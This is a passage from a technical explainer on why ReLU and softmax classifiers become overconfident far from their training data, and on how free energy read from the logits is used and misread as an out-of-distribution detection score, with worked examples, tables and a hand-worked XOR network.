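An older type of classifier behaves in the opposite way. In a radial basis function network, each hidden unit has a centre, and its output depends on how far the input is from that centre. In the version that Hein and colleagues analysed, the centres are the training examples x_1, …, x_N, and the logit for class k is

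z_k(x) = Σ_l w_kl exp(−γ ‖x − x_l‖²)

where w_kl is a learned weight and γ controls how quickly a unit's output falls with distance. Far from every training example, all the units output almost zero. The logits all approach zero too, so the gaps vanish and each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K.

The proof also gives the distance at which this happens. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example, and let A be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

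r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

With two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 2.5. Weights a hundred times as large would raise it only to about 3.3, because the exponential decay is so fast.

The crucial property is that the logit gaps shrink to zero away from the data. It isn't enough for them to stop growing, because a gap that levels off at 10 still gives a confidence of 0.99995. Hein and colleagues described obtaining a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

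A uniform answer can also be wrong. For the two Gaussian classes, a radial basis network would give 0.5 far from the data, even where one class is overwhelmingly more likely. Both networks extrapolate by a rule built into their units, with no data there to correct them. But the radial basis network's answer is safer if the aim is to avoid relying on a label without evidence.

### How confident ordinary networks were

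Hein and colleagues also measured the confidence of four networks after ordinary training with a weight decay of 0.0005. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on SVHN's house numbers and 0.825 on noise. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast.

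They also optimised the noise to raise the confidence as much as possible, changing each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average confidence reached 1.000, but the optimised images still had no visible structure resembling the training images.

In a separate experiment, they multiplied random noise images by a factor that started at 1 and increased until confidence reached 99.9%. The last column of the table gives the median final factor over 10,000 trials.

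| Training set | Confidence on own test images | On noise | On optimised noise | Median factor for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 9.9 |

The same researchers also trained networks to be uncertain about noise. These networks could still reach 99.9% confidence, but on three of the four datasets they needed larger factors to do so.

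Most of the scaled images weren't valid, because some pixel values exceeded the maximum. With those values clipped to the maximum, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, which makes the image mostly white. The theorem doesn't predict what a network will do with such an image, so this result is evidence about these four networks only.

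Newer measurements show a similar pattern. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested 14 trained models. Using confidence to detect SVHN images gave an AUROC of 0.890, above the 0.850 that Hein and colleagues measured for their CIFAR-10 network. A score based on whether the prediction stays the same when noise is added did slightly better, at 0.910.

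Confidence still fails to detect inputs that someone has optimised. In the same tests, an attack that changed each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range lowered the AUROC of confidence for detecting the attacked images to 0.370. With a limit of 8/255, the AUROC fell to 0.023 because the attack made the models far more confident than they were on ordinary images. Hein and colleagues had found an AUROC of 0.035 on optimised noise for their CIFAR-10 network.

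Average confidence can also hide the worst cases. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* shows that ordinarily trained models still have a long tail of very confident predictions on clearly unfamiliar images, including at ImageNet scale.

Confidence can be a worse guide to errors on unaltered photographs than on noisy ones. In one of their ImageNet-scale tests, Shin and Kim used confidence to tell correct predictions from errors. The AUROC was about 0.85 on photographs with added noise, but only 0.55 on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a standard network misclassifies them. These photographs belong to known classes, so the test measures how well confidence detects errors, not new classes. Still, distance in the theorem's sense does not explain the low score.

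### Inputs with no upper limit

The theorem matters most for quantities that can keep growing, such as dates, prices and some sensor readings. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) extended it to cases where only some of the inputs grow. The fixed inputs contribute a constant to each first-layer unit, and we can add that constant to the unit's bias. This leaves a ReLU network that takes only the growing inputs, so the original theorem applies if the classes differ in their slopes on those inputs. A network that ignored the date wouldn't become more confident as the years passed.

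Hoffmann and Klein trained a ReLU network to sort people into three groups (cognitively normal, mildly impaired, or with Alzheimer's disease) from a brain scan and its date. The training data came from a study phase that ran from 2005 to 2008. On other scans from that phase, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.10. It rose to 0.52 for scans from 2016 to 2022 and to 0.55 for scans from 2023 to 2025. Averaging over plausible values of the last layer's weights, instead of using a single estimate, reduced the later gaps to 0.38 and 0.34.

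These results fit the theorem but don't isolate its effect. The later sets contain only 92 and 11 scans, and the network made many more mistakes on them, which widens the gap even if confidence stays the same. Another ReLU network, which also used each person's earlier scans, had gaps of only 0.22 and 0.28, although the theorem applies to it too.

A simulation with ten levels of disease severity gives a better idea of how close a network can come to the limit. The researchers trained a network on data from a 14-month period and tested it on dates up to about four and a half years outside that period. Accuracy fell from 78% to 14%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.64. The average confidence therefore can't have been much above 0.78, which is far too high for a model that is right 14% of the time but still well short of 1.

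### Images, normalisation and other activations

Pixel values have a maximum, so scaling up an image along a ray eventually takes it outside the space of valid images. An image with a fully white pixel can't be scaled up at all without clipping. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argue that the usual two-dimensional drawings of overconfidence are misleading for this reason. In a plane, the most obvious way to create an unfamiliar point is to scale up a familiar one. But scaling up an image of a digit only makes the digit brighter, and it isn't clear that a detector should reject it.

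Many current networks also contain layers that the theorem doesn't cover, such as layer normalisation. This takes the outputs of one layer for a single input, subtracts their average and divides by their spread. If the outputs all become ten times as large, the spread does too, and the result barely changes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) proves that confidence can tend to 1 only if the gap between the winning logit and every other logit grows without limit. Layer normalisation keeps everything computed after it within fixed bounds, so the gap can't grow without limit unless a connection bypasses the normalised layer.

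Batch normalisation doesn't give this protection. After training, it subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both stored from the training data. These values are the same for every input, so the operation is linear and the logits can still grow.

The bound under layer normalisation also depends on the learned weights, and it can be high. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses how training affects it in infinitely wide networks that predict a number and are trained to convergence by gradient descent. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit. With at least one normalised layer anywhere in the network, the average prediction over random starting weights stays bounded for any training set. In experiments with finite networks on three one-dimensional problems, networks without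 normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while the outputs of normalised networks soon levelled off.

Their guarantee depends on how training selects the weights. Ziomek and colleagues also show that some networks with layer normalisation fit the training data equally well but produce arbitrarily large outputs. For a classifier, a bounded gap limits how close confidence can get to 1, but confidence can still be high.

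The activation, the function each unit applies to its sum, also matters. Rocha and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce x² for x between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that range. The ReLU network's output continued in a straight line. The output of a network with sigmoid units, whose values always lie between 0 and 1, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. If these outputs were gaps between two logits, the sigmoid network's confidence would level off only about two parts in a billion below 1.

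Many Transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that grows for large positive sums and approaches zero for large negative ones. A GELU network's output normally grows on both sides, because units with positive input weights grow on the right and units with negative input weights grow on the left. The GELU network's outputs were about 1,180 at x = −200 and about 1,100 at x = 200. In wider tests, 14 of 15 GELU networks grew on both sides. The other had only positive input weights, so its output settled at a constant on the left, much like the single-unit ReLU network in the earlier example.

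Smooth activations therefore don't remove the linear growth, but layer normalisation just before the last layer of a Transformer classifier removes it from the logits, regardless of how the hidden units behave.

### Drift towards a constant

Evidence from images suggests the opposite. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is usually close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. With ten equally common classes, confidence would fall to 0.1 if the output reached that prediction.

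The researchers tested image and text networks, including a Transformer, with three training losses. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a separate, simple model to distinguish it from the training set. The easier the two sets were to tell apart, the closer the main network's predictions tended to be to the constant.

The researchers traced the drift to the size of the signal passing through the network. Each layer responds mainly to certain combinations of the features it receives. Unfamiliar images match these combinations less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the biases increasingly determine the output. The researchers also calculated a network's output with no signal in one of its last layers, and it was close to the best constant prediction. They saw similar trends in networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation and with neither,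 so the drift can occur without normalisation.

Drift can make outputs grow as well as shrink. Some of the networks predicted a number together with a measure of its uncertainty, and this uncertainty grew as the inputs became less familiar.

Kang and colleagues used the drift to make a classifier more cautious. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for choosing the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so a network that makes the best constant prediction will abstain. As the images became noisier, the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier drifting in the same way would still choose a class, because it can't abstain.

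Predictions do not always drift towards the constant. Adversarial digits produced a stronger signal than ordinary digits, and predictions moved away from the constant. In networks that estimated people's ages from photographs, predictions drifted towards the constant when the researchers blurred the faces, but the predicted ages rose when they added speckled noise. Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

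The evidence is also weaker for new classes, because most of the test sets contained familiar classes in a new form, such as sketches of ImageNet objects. In the test on Amazon reviews, the researchers kept only unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. This probably exaggerates the drift, since classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

Drift can also stop far short of the constant. The CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues tested was less confident on noise than on its own test images, as we would expect from Kang and colleagues' findings. But its confidence fell only from 0.949 to 0.825, whereas a full drift would have lowered it to 0.1.

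### Why confidence still separates many unfamiliar images

Pearce and colleagues offer a related explanation for why confidence is a fairly good detector despite the theorem. A network's last layer holds one weight vector for each class, and the logit depends on how long the image's feature vector is and how well it lines up with that weight vector. If the weight vectors have length 1 and spread out evenly, and the features are equally badly aligned with all the other classes, the confidence is

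p = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−r (1/(K − 1) + c)))

Here r is the length of the feature vector, and c is the cosine of the angle between that vector and the weights of the winning class, so c = 1 when the two point in the same direction. With ten classes, r = 10 and c = 0.9 give a confidence of 0.9996. Halving r lowers the confidence to 0.95, and also reducing c to 0.5 lowers it to 0.70.

Unfamiliar images tend to have smaller values of both r and c, because they lack the features that distinguish the training classes or contain them in unusual combinations. Brightening an image increases r. In a ReLU network, making an image ten times as bright makes its feature vector roughly ten times as long and keeps its direction about the same, which raises the confidence of 0.70 to almost 1.

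The theorem and the evidence of drift can both be right about the same network because changing what an image contains usually weakens its features, while multiplying it by a large number strengthens them. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis is also compatible with the theorem. It covers only inputs of length 1 or less, and the ReLU networks in its main part have no biases, so doubling an input exactly doubles the output.

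The arrangement of the last layer's weights also affects how well a network separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three of the MNIST digits, either fixing the last layer's weights in various positions or learning them in training, and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case, but the AUROC for telling clothing from digits was high only when the weights were evenly spread or learned. Even spacing leaves more room near the boundaries between classes, where confidence is low. Trained networks had roughly even spacing without any constraint requiring it.

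In another test, the researchers shrank the digits to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a network on them, and gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognisable traces of the digits. At least for this small network, high confidence was therefore not scattered arbitrarily over the possible images.

Pearce and colleagues then estimated how much of the remaining failure comes from extrapolation. They trained ResNet-18 networks on each of five image datasets, using the other four as unfamiliar data. The average AUROC was 0.884 for a score based on how evenly the probabilities were spread over the classes, and 0.926 for one based on how densely the training images covered the surrounding feature space.

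They attributed the difference of 0.042 to two causes that the test can't separate. The classifier is more confident on some unfamiliar images than on its training data, and it has low confidence on some familiar images because they are ambiguous. They attributed the remaining 0.074 to unfamiliar images whose features overlap with those of familiar ones, which is the problem Li and colleagues found with cats and dogs. This figure may be too high, since it includes everything that the density estimate missed for other reasons.

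The losses also varied widely between datasets. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the loss from overlapping features was 0.175, compared with 0.020 from the other two causes. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the loss was 0.015 from overlap and 0.097 from the others. Extrapolation may therefore matter a good deal on simple datasets, even if overlap causes more loss on average.

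Pretraining on ImageNet almost removed both problems in their tests. Networks fine-tuned on satellite images, cancer scans, pets, flowers or bean leaves averaged an AUROC of 0.990 using confidence alone, and the density score was nearly perfect. But each network only had to tell apart images as different as satellite images and flowers. The photographs in ImageNet-OOD are much closer to the training data, and Li and colleagues found that the two still overlapped somewhat, even in the features of a large pretrained model.

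## How an energy landscape is read from a classifier

Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. The logits 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 102, 101 and 100, because softmax cancels out their overall level. In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) used that level to measure how plausible the input itself is. Their method works for any softmax classifier and doesn't change its weights.

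### From logits to energies

A standard rule turns an energy function E into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs, and dividing exp(−E(x)) by Z makes the total probability 1. Lowering an input's energy by one unit makes that input e (about 2.7) times as likely.

Grathwohl and colleagues define the energy of an input with a label as minus that label's logit, so E(x, y) = −z_y(x). The rule then gives a joint density over inputs and labels:

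p(x, y) = exp(z_y(x)) / Z

Here Z also sums over the labels. Adding up the joint density over all K labels gives the density of the input alone:

p(x) = [exp(z_1(x)) + … + exp(z_K(x))] / Z = exp(−F(x)) / Z

F(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k(x))

F is the free energy. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the softmax formula for p(y|x), so the joint model predicts the same class probabilities as the original classifier.

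The logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse become energies of −2, −1 and 0. The exponentials of the logits add up to 11.11, so the free energy is −log 11.11 = −2.41. The free energy is always below the lowest label energy, by at most log K for K labels, which is why some papers call it a soft minimum. With logits of 102, 101 and 100, the free energy would be −102.41.

Nobody can compute Z for a typical image network, but comparing two inputs doesn't require it. In an example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), a CIFAR-10 classifier had a confidence of 1.0 on a photograph from its own test set and 0.99 on a house number from SVHN, but the free energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The difference of 4.08 means that the network's implied density is about 59 times as high for the photograph as for the house number. This implied density may have nothing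 to do with how often such images really occur.

### What training pushes up

*A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) describes training as shaping an energy surface. The loss should lower the energy of correct answers and raise the energy of incorrect ones. If it only lowers energy, the model can often minimize the loss by assigning the same low energy everywhere, which LeCun and colleagues call a collapsed solution.

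Some models avoid collapse by design. If the energy is half the squared difference between a prediction and an answer, it forms a parabola of fixed width, so moving the bottom towards the correct answer raises the energy of answers far from it. Most networks have no such constraint, so their loss needs a second term that raises the energy of other answers.

For a model of p(x), the loss for one example is E(x) + log Z. As *NAE, Statistically* (2026) explains, following the gradient of this loss lowers the energy of training data and, through the log Z term, raises the energy of samples drawn from the model. If the model wrongly gives static low energy, it will tend to generate static, and training will then raise the energy of static.

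Cross-entropy has a second term too, but it acts elsewhere:

−log p(y|x) = −z_y(x) + log Σ_k exp(z_k(x)) = E(x, y) − F(x)

The loss is the gap between the energy of the correct label and the free energy of the same input. Its derivative with respect to each logit is p_k − 1 for the correct label and p_k for every other label. In the cat example, training pushes the energy of "cat" down with a force of 0.33, and pushes "dog" up with a force of 0.24 and "horse" up with a force of 0.09. The two upward forces add up to the downward one, and all three act on label energies for the same photograph.

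LeCun and colleagues say the loss for one example depends on a "slice" of the energy surface, where the input stays fixed and only the answer varies. Changing the weights also changes the energies of other inputs, since all inputs share the same network. But if the energy of a noise image falls as a result, the loss is unaffected.

### Common offsets

Suppose we add the same amount c(x) to every logit for an input x, where c can be any function of the input. The new probabilities are

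exp(z_k + c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c) = e^c exp(z_k) / (e^c Σ_j exp(z_j)) = p(k|x)

Since the probabilities don't change, neither does the cross-entropy loss on any example. The free energy does change, because the factor e^c stays inside the logarithm:

F_new(x) = −log(e^c Σ_k exp(z_k)) = F(x) − c(x)

We can therefore give a classifier any free-energy landscape G(x) by using the offset c(x) = F(x) − G(x). Choosing G = 0 makes the landscape flat, and choosing G = −F turns every valley into a hill.

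Grathwohl and colleagues call this an extra degree of freedom in the logits and use it by adding a training term for p(x) that determines the offset. Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023) give the same proof in *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* and note that standard classifier training does not optimise p(x).

The two Gaussian classes from earlier, centred on −1 and +1, show how much the offset matters. If we use the logarithms of the class densities as logits and leave out constants, the logits are −(x + 1)²/2 and −(x − 1)²/2, and their free energy matches −log p(x) up to a constant. Adding x²/2 to both logits gives the straight lines −x − 1/2 and x − 1/2 instead.

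| x | Probability of B | Free energy, quadratic logits | Free energy, linear logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| 1 | 0.88 | −0.13 | −0.63 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 2.00 | −2.50 |
| 10 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 40.5 | −9.5 |

Both versions are perfect classifiers. The quadratic logits give x = 10 an extremely high energy, as an implausible input should have, while the linear logits give it the lowest energy in the table.

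*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) gives this counterexample for any number of Gaussian classes with the same spread. A single-layer classifier would learn the linear version, because its logits must be linear in the input.

### The claim that energy follows density

Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the free energy of an ordinary classifier as "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". They argue this partly from the formula p(x) = exp(−F(x))/Z. But that formula defines the implied density, so it holds for any logits, including both versions in the table.

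They also argue that training pushes down the free energy of familiar data. This is often correct. If we treat the logits of a training example as free to move, a small gradient step of size η changes its free energy by

ΔF ≈ η (Σ_k p_k² − p_y)

where p_y is the probability of the correct label. In the cat example, Σp² is 0.51 and p_y is 0.67, so the free energy falls. If the correct label were "horse", with a probability of only 0.09, it would rise. Because Σp² can't exceed the largest probability, the free energy never rises at this order when the classifier already ranks the correct label first. Most training examples eventually satisfy that condition.

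But energy aligns with density only if familiar inputs have lower energy than unfamiliar ones, and lowering the energy of familiar inputs doesn't guarantee this. For example, a classifier for the two Gaussian classes can have logits −wx and wx. When training raises w from 0.9 to its ideal value of 1, the free energy falls by 0.07 at x = 1 and by 1.0 at x = 10, where there is almost certainly no training data.

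Yixuan Li, one of Liu's co-authors, also co-wrote two papers that qualify the claim, the one with Morteza and *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024). The 2024 paper says that an energy score from unconstrained logits "does not necessarily reflect the log-likelihood". The original claim still appears in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), which says that typical examples of the real data have low energy. Its proof establishes only that free energy follows the negative log-likelihood of the "model-implied" density, which is true by definition.

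Burapacheep and Li try to restore the link between energy and density by scaling each feature vector to length 1. They assume that the features h of class k scatter around a direction μ_k, with a density proportional to exp(κ μ_k · h), where κ sets how tightly they cluster. If this is true and the classes are equally common, the log-sum-exp of the logits κ μ_k · h equals the log-density of the features plus a constant. However, training still maximises the probability of the correct label given the features, which doesn't ensure that the features have the assumed distribution. The density is also over features rather than images, so a dog whose features match a cat's would get the same energy as the cat.

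Adding a loss on other inputs determines the energy more directly. Liu and colleagues' second method fine-tunes the network with extra outlier images, penalising familiar images whose energy is above a level m_in and outliers whose energy is below a higher level m_out. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved that the best possible solution is

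F(x) = m_out − (m_out − m_in) p(in|x)

where p(in|x) is the probability that x comes from the familiar set rather than the outlier set. The loss now fixes the offset, but the energy follows the ratio of the two densities, not p(x) itself. The two give the same ranking if the outliers are uniform noise.

If a classifier is trained only with cross-entropy, any alignment must come from the architecture and the optimiser. Some alignment does occur on images. For example, Wei and colleagues found longer logit vectors for CIFAR-10 photographs than for house numbers, although the loss did not require this.

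### How gradient descent fixes the offset

Gradient descent usually keeps the common offset close to a particular value, for reasons unrelated to how common an input is. Let h be the feature vector that enters the last layer, so that z_k = w_k · h + b_k, where w_k is the weight vector for class k and b_k its bias. For one training example, the gradient for w_k is

(p_k − t_k) h

where t_k is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The p_k and the t_k both add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero over the classes. Each step of plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the class weight vectors exactly where it was. The same is true of the biases.

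Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive this from the fact that the loss doesn't change when we shift all the class weights together. They compare it to conservation laws in physics, which also follow from symmetries. With weight decay, the sum of the class weights shrinks exponentially towards zero at a rate that doesn't depend on the data. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, it would halve about every 14,000 steps. In VGG-16, an image network, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, the measured sums matched the prediction almost perfectly. Very strong momentum made the sums oscillate as they shrank, also as predicted.

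The result depends on the loss. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) shows that the average class weight stays at its initial value under softmax cross-entropy but decays to zero under squared error, even without weight decay.

Without weight decay, the logits sum to about zero only if their initial sum was small. That sum is usually small because most networks start with small random weights centred on zero. With ten classes, weights of typical size 0.025 and a feature vector of length 10, the average logit would be around 0.08, while the gaps between logits often exceed 10 after training.

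The optimiser also matters. Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam scales each weight's step by that weight's own recent gradients, so the steps for different classes no longer have to cancel.

Rounding can also break the balance. *A proof of convergence of multi-class logistic regression network* (2019) recommends occasionally subtracting the average class weight to stop rounding errors from accumulating, and *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) studies how the constraint fails in low-precision arithmetic. For example, if the probability of the correct label rounds to exactly 1, its gradient becomes zero while the tiny gradients of the other labels remain nonzero, so the sum drifts.

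### When low energy means high confidence

Suppose that the logits sum to exactly zero. Since log p_k = z_k + F, averaging over the classes gives

F(x) = (1/K) Σ_k log p(k|x)

The free energy is then the average log-probability of the classes, so it contains no information about p(x) that the classifier's probabilities don't. As we saw earlier, the same perfect classifier can fit both bell-shaped data and data spread evenly over a wide range. If its logits sum to zero, it also has the same energy landscape in both cases.

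With two classes and a gap of z, the logits are z/2 and −z/2, so

F = −log(e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2)) = −log(2 cosh(z/2))

LeCun and colleagues' two-class model has the same form. Its labels are −1 and +1, and its energy is the negative of the label times the network's output.

| Logit gap | Confidence | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −1.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | −2.02 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −5.00 |

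Lower energy always means higher confidence here, so the two scores rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC. The exception is inputs whose confidences have all rounded to 1, which energy can still separate.

With more than two classes, confidence and energy match only approximately. The logits 2, −1 and −1 give a confidence of 0.91 and a free energy of −2.09. The logits 2, 2 and −4 give a confidence of only 0.50 but a lower free energy, −2.69. This difference can make energy a better measure of familiarity. A familiar photograph that contains both a cat and a dog should have low confidence, but its energy can stay low because both logits are high.

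Liu and colleagues derive a relationship that holds for any number of classes and any offset:

log(confidence) = F(x) + largest logit

In the paper's experiments, familiar images tended to have lower free energy and a higher largest logit, and these differences partly cancel when the confidence is computed. For the house number image, the free energy was −7.11 and the largest logit must have been about 7.10, so the logarithm of the confidence was only about −0.01.

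The same formula shows that an offset can reverse the link between energy and confidence. If we subtract each input's largest logit from all of its logits, the free energy becomes the logarithm of the confidence. Low energy then means low confidence, although the predictions haven't changed.

This problem can occur in practice. Many two-class networks output a single number z and treat it as the log-odds of class B, which is equivalent to using logits of 0 for A and z for B. The free energy is then −log(1 + e^z), which is about −10 when the network is nearly certain of B (z = 10) but about 0 when it is equally certain of A (z = −10). The network's landscape would therefore have a deep valley only on B's side. With logits of −z/2 and z/2, the classifier would give the same probabilities, but its landscape would have two equally deep valleys.

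Training on other inputs can also weaken the link, because the loss can then change the offset. In *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2021) trained text classifiers both to predict labels and to distinguish real from generated text. On film reviews, texts with higher energy tended to get less confident predictions. One sarcastic review had an energy of −7.57, and the classifier gave the wrong label a probability of 0.655, compared with 0.994 after ordinary training. But the researchers didn't find this pattern on every dataset. One exception was deciding whether a sentence answers a question. That task also has only two labels, so if the logits had summed to zero, higher energy would always have meant lower confidence.

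### The landscape near and far from the data

A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and every logit is linear within each one. The free energy is minus the log-sum-exp of the logits, so within a region it can only be flat or curve downwards, and it can't form a bowl. A valley around the data needs a bend where several regions meet, and training with cross-entropy doesn't require the network to create such a bend.

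The landscape can also be flat in directions where inputs differ greatly. If the last layer turns 512 features into ten logits, the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any logit. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) identifies these directions, and those in which the logits barely change, as blind spots for energy. Features that a classifier ignores, such as the measurement v in the earlier example, have a similar effect.

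Hein and colleagues proved that, far from the data, the gaps between logits grow linearly along almost any ray. If the logits also sum to zero, the largest must keep rising, so the free energy falls without limit. In the earlier network with one hidden unit, the free energy would be −0.72 at x = 1, −5.0 at x = 20 and −50 at x = 200. If the sum is small but not zero, it can also grow with distance, so the conclusion requires the sum to grow more slowly than the gaps.

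Such a landscape doesn't define a probability density over unbounded space. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) states that a density requires the integral of exp(−E(x)) to be finite. If the energy falls forever, the integral is infinite and no value of Z makes the total probability 1. The integral also diverges if the energy levels off, as it does in a radial basis function network, where the logits approach zero far away and the free energy approaches −log K. The energy therefore has to keep rising with distance.

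Elflein analyses a network whose free energy rises as its features grow along a ray. Its last layer has only negative weights and receives ReLU features, which are never negative, so every logit falls as the features grow. Gradient descent on cross-entropy would not normally produce these class weights, because they don't sum to zero. High energy also doesn't imply low confidence here. If two logits are −α and −2α at distance α, the free energy rises roughly like α, but the gap between the logits is also α, so the confidence still tends to 1 as α grows.

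Because pixel values are bounded, the integral over images is finite for any ordinary network, so the implied density exists. But that density can still be highest for images that no camera would produce.

### Drawing the landscape

When inputs have two coordinates, we can evaluate the free energy on a grid and colour each point by the result. *DeepView* (2019), a method for visualising classifiers, treats this case as trivial. The plotted range can still mislead readers about where the energy is lowest. In the example with linear logits, the lowest points on a plot from −3 to 3 are at its edges, and widening the range to between −10 and 10 moves them to the new edges. A colour scale that stops at the lowest energy of the training data would hide this continuing fall. A grid can also miss features narrower than its spacing.

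A full grid is impossible for images. Even with only two brightness levels per pixel, a grid for 28 by 28 images would need 2⁷⁸⁴ points, or about 10²³⁶.

The usual substitute is a flat slice through three real images, which *Model X-ray* (2024) describes for maps of predicted classes. First we subtract image 1 from image 2 and scale the difference to length 1, which gives a direction e₁. Then we subtract image 1 from image 3, remove the part that lies along e₁, and scale the rest to length 1, which gives e₂. Every point on the slice is an image of the form

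x = x₁ + a e₁ + b e₂

and we can colour it by its free energy instead of its class. Most of these images are not natural. The point halfway between a frog and a ship is a double exposure of both, and points outside the triangle may have pixel values beyond the permitted range. A ridge between two photographs may therefore only mean that the network gives double exposures a high energy.

A slice also omits nearly all directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so two valleys that look separate may be connected through the other 3,070 dimensions. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) builds two-dimensional patches meant to stay inside a single class. It cautions that the patches have finite resolution and that the computation they require depends on how the researcher chooses the starting images. Researchers can instead compress all the data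 into two dimensions, but according to *DeepView*, an ordinary projection may preserve differences in brightness rather than in what the pictures show.

Instead of drawing a surface, we can release a random image onto the landscape and let it move downhill. Grathwohl and colleagues use a procedure called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which repeats the step

x_new = x − (α/2) ∇F(x) + ε

Here ∇F is the direction in which the energy rises fastest, α is the step size, and ε is random noise with variance α. If the implied density exists and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the images eventually become samples from that density. In practice, researchers run a limited number of steps and often set the noise separately from the step size, which biases the result. Sustek and colleagues found that images generated this way did not always have energies comparable to those of the training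 data, even in networks trained to model p(x).

Descent is good at finding low-energy images that look nothing like the data. For a two-class network whose logits sum to zero, lowering the energy is the same as raising the confidence, so descent is the kind of search that Hein and colleagues ran on noise. But descent can't show how much of the input space such images occupy, and it may fail to find one because of where it started or how many steps it took.

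Liu and colleagues plotted histograms of the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images on the same axis. Confidence formed a sharp spike for familiar images, while energy was more spread out. A histogram covers only the datasets chosen for it, and it doesn't show where the images lie in relation to each other. The zero point of energy is also arbitrary. Adding 100 to every logit moves the whole energy histogram by 100, so we can't compare the raw energies of two networks.

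Even with a perfect energy function, the input with the lowest energy isn't necessarily the most typical. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that an input can have a high density and still be nearly impossible to draw, because the region around it is so small. For a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions with variance 1 in each dimension, the energy is lowest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 55 units away, where the energy is about 1,536 higher. A detector that rejects only high energies would accept the centre as the most familiar input, although the data would almost never include inputs near it.

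## XOR worked by hand: confidence spreading from four points

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is a problem small enough to show these effects by hand. It has two inputs, each −1 or +1. The points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are labeled "different", and (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are labeled "same".

No linear classifier can solve XOR. Such a classifier computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and answers "different" when z is positive. Halfway between two points, z equals the average of its values at those points. The two "different" points and the two "same" points share a midpoint at (0, 0), so z would have to be both positive and negative there. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, credit Minsky and Papert with proving in 1969 that a single unit can't compute XOR, and use the result to show why networks need several layers.

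XOR is useful for studying unfamiliar inputs because it has only four possible inputs. The training set contains all four, so a network that makes no training errors also makes no test errors, as Brutzkus and Globerson (2018) point out in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?* Every other point in the plane is out of distribution by definition, and more data would add no information about those points.

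### A network with two hidden units

Two ReLU units are enough. One outputs the larger of zero and x₁ + x₂, and the other outputs the larger of zero and −(x₁ + x₂). Their outputs add up to |x₁ + x₂|, which the last layer turns into a logit gap in favour of "different":

z = 5(1 − |x₁ + x₂|)

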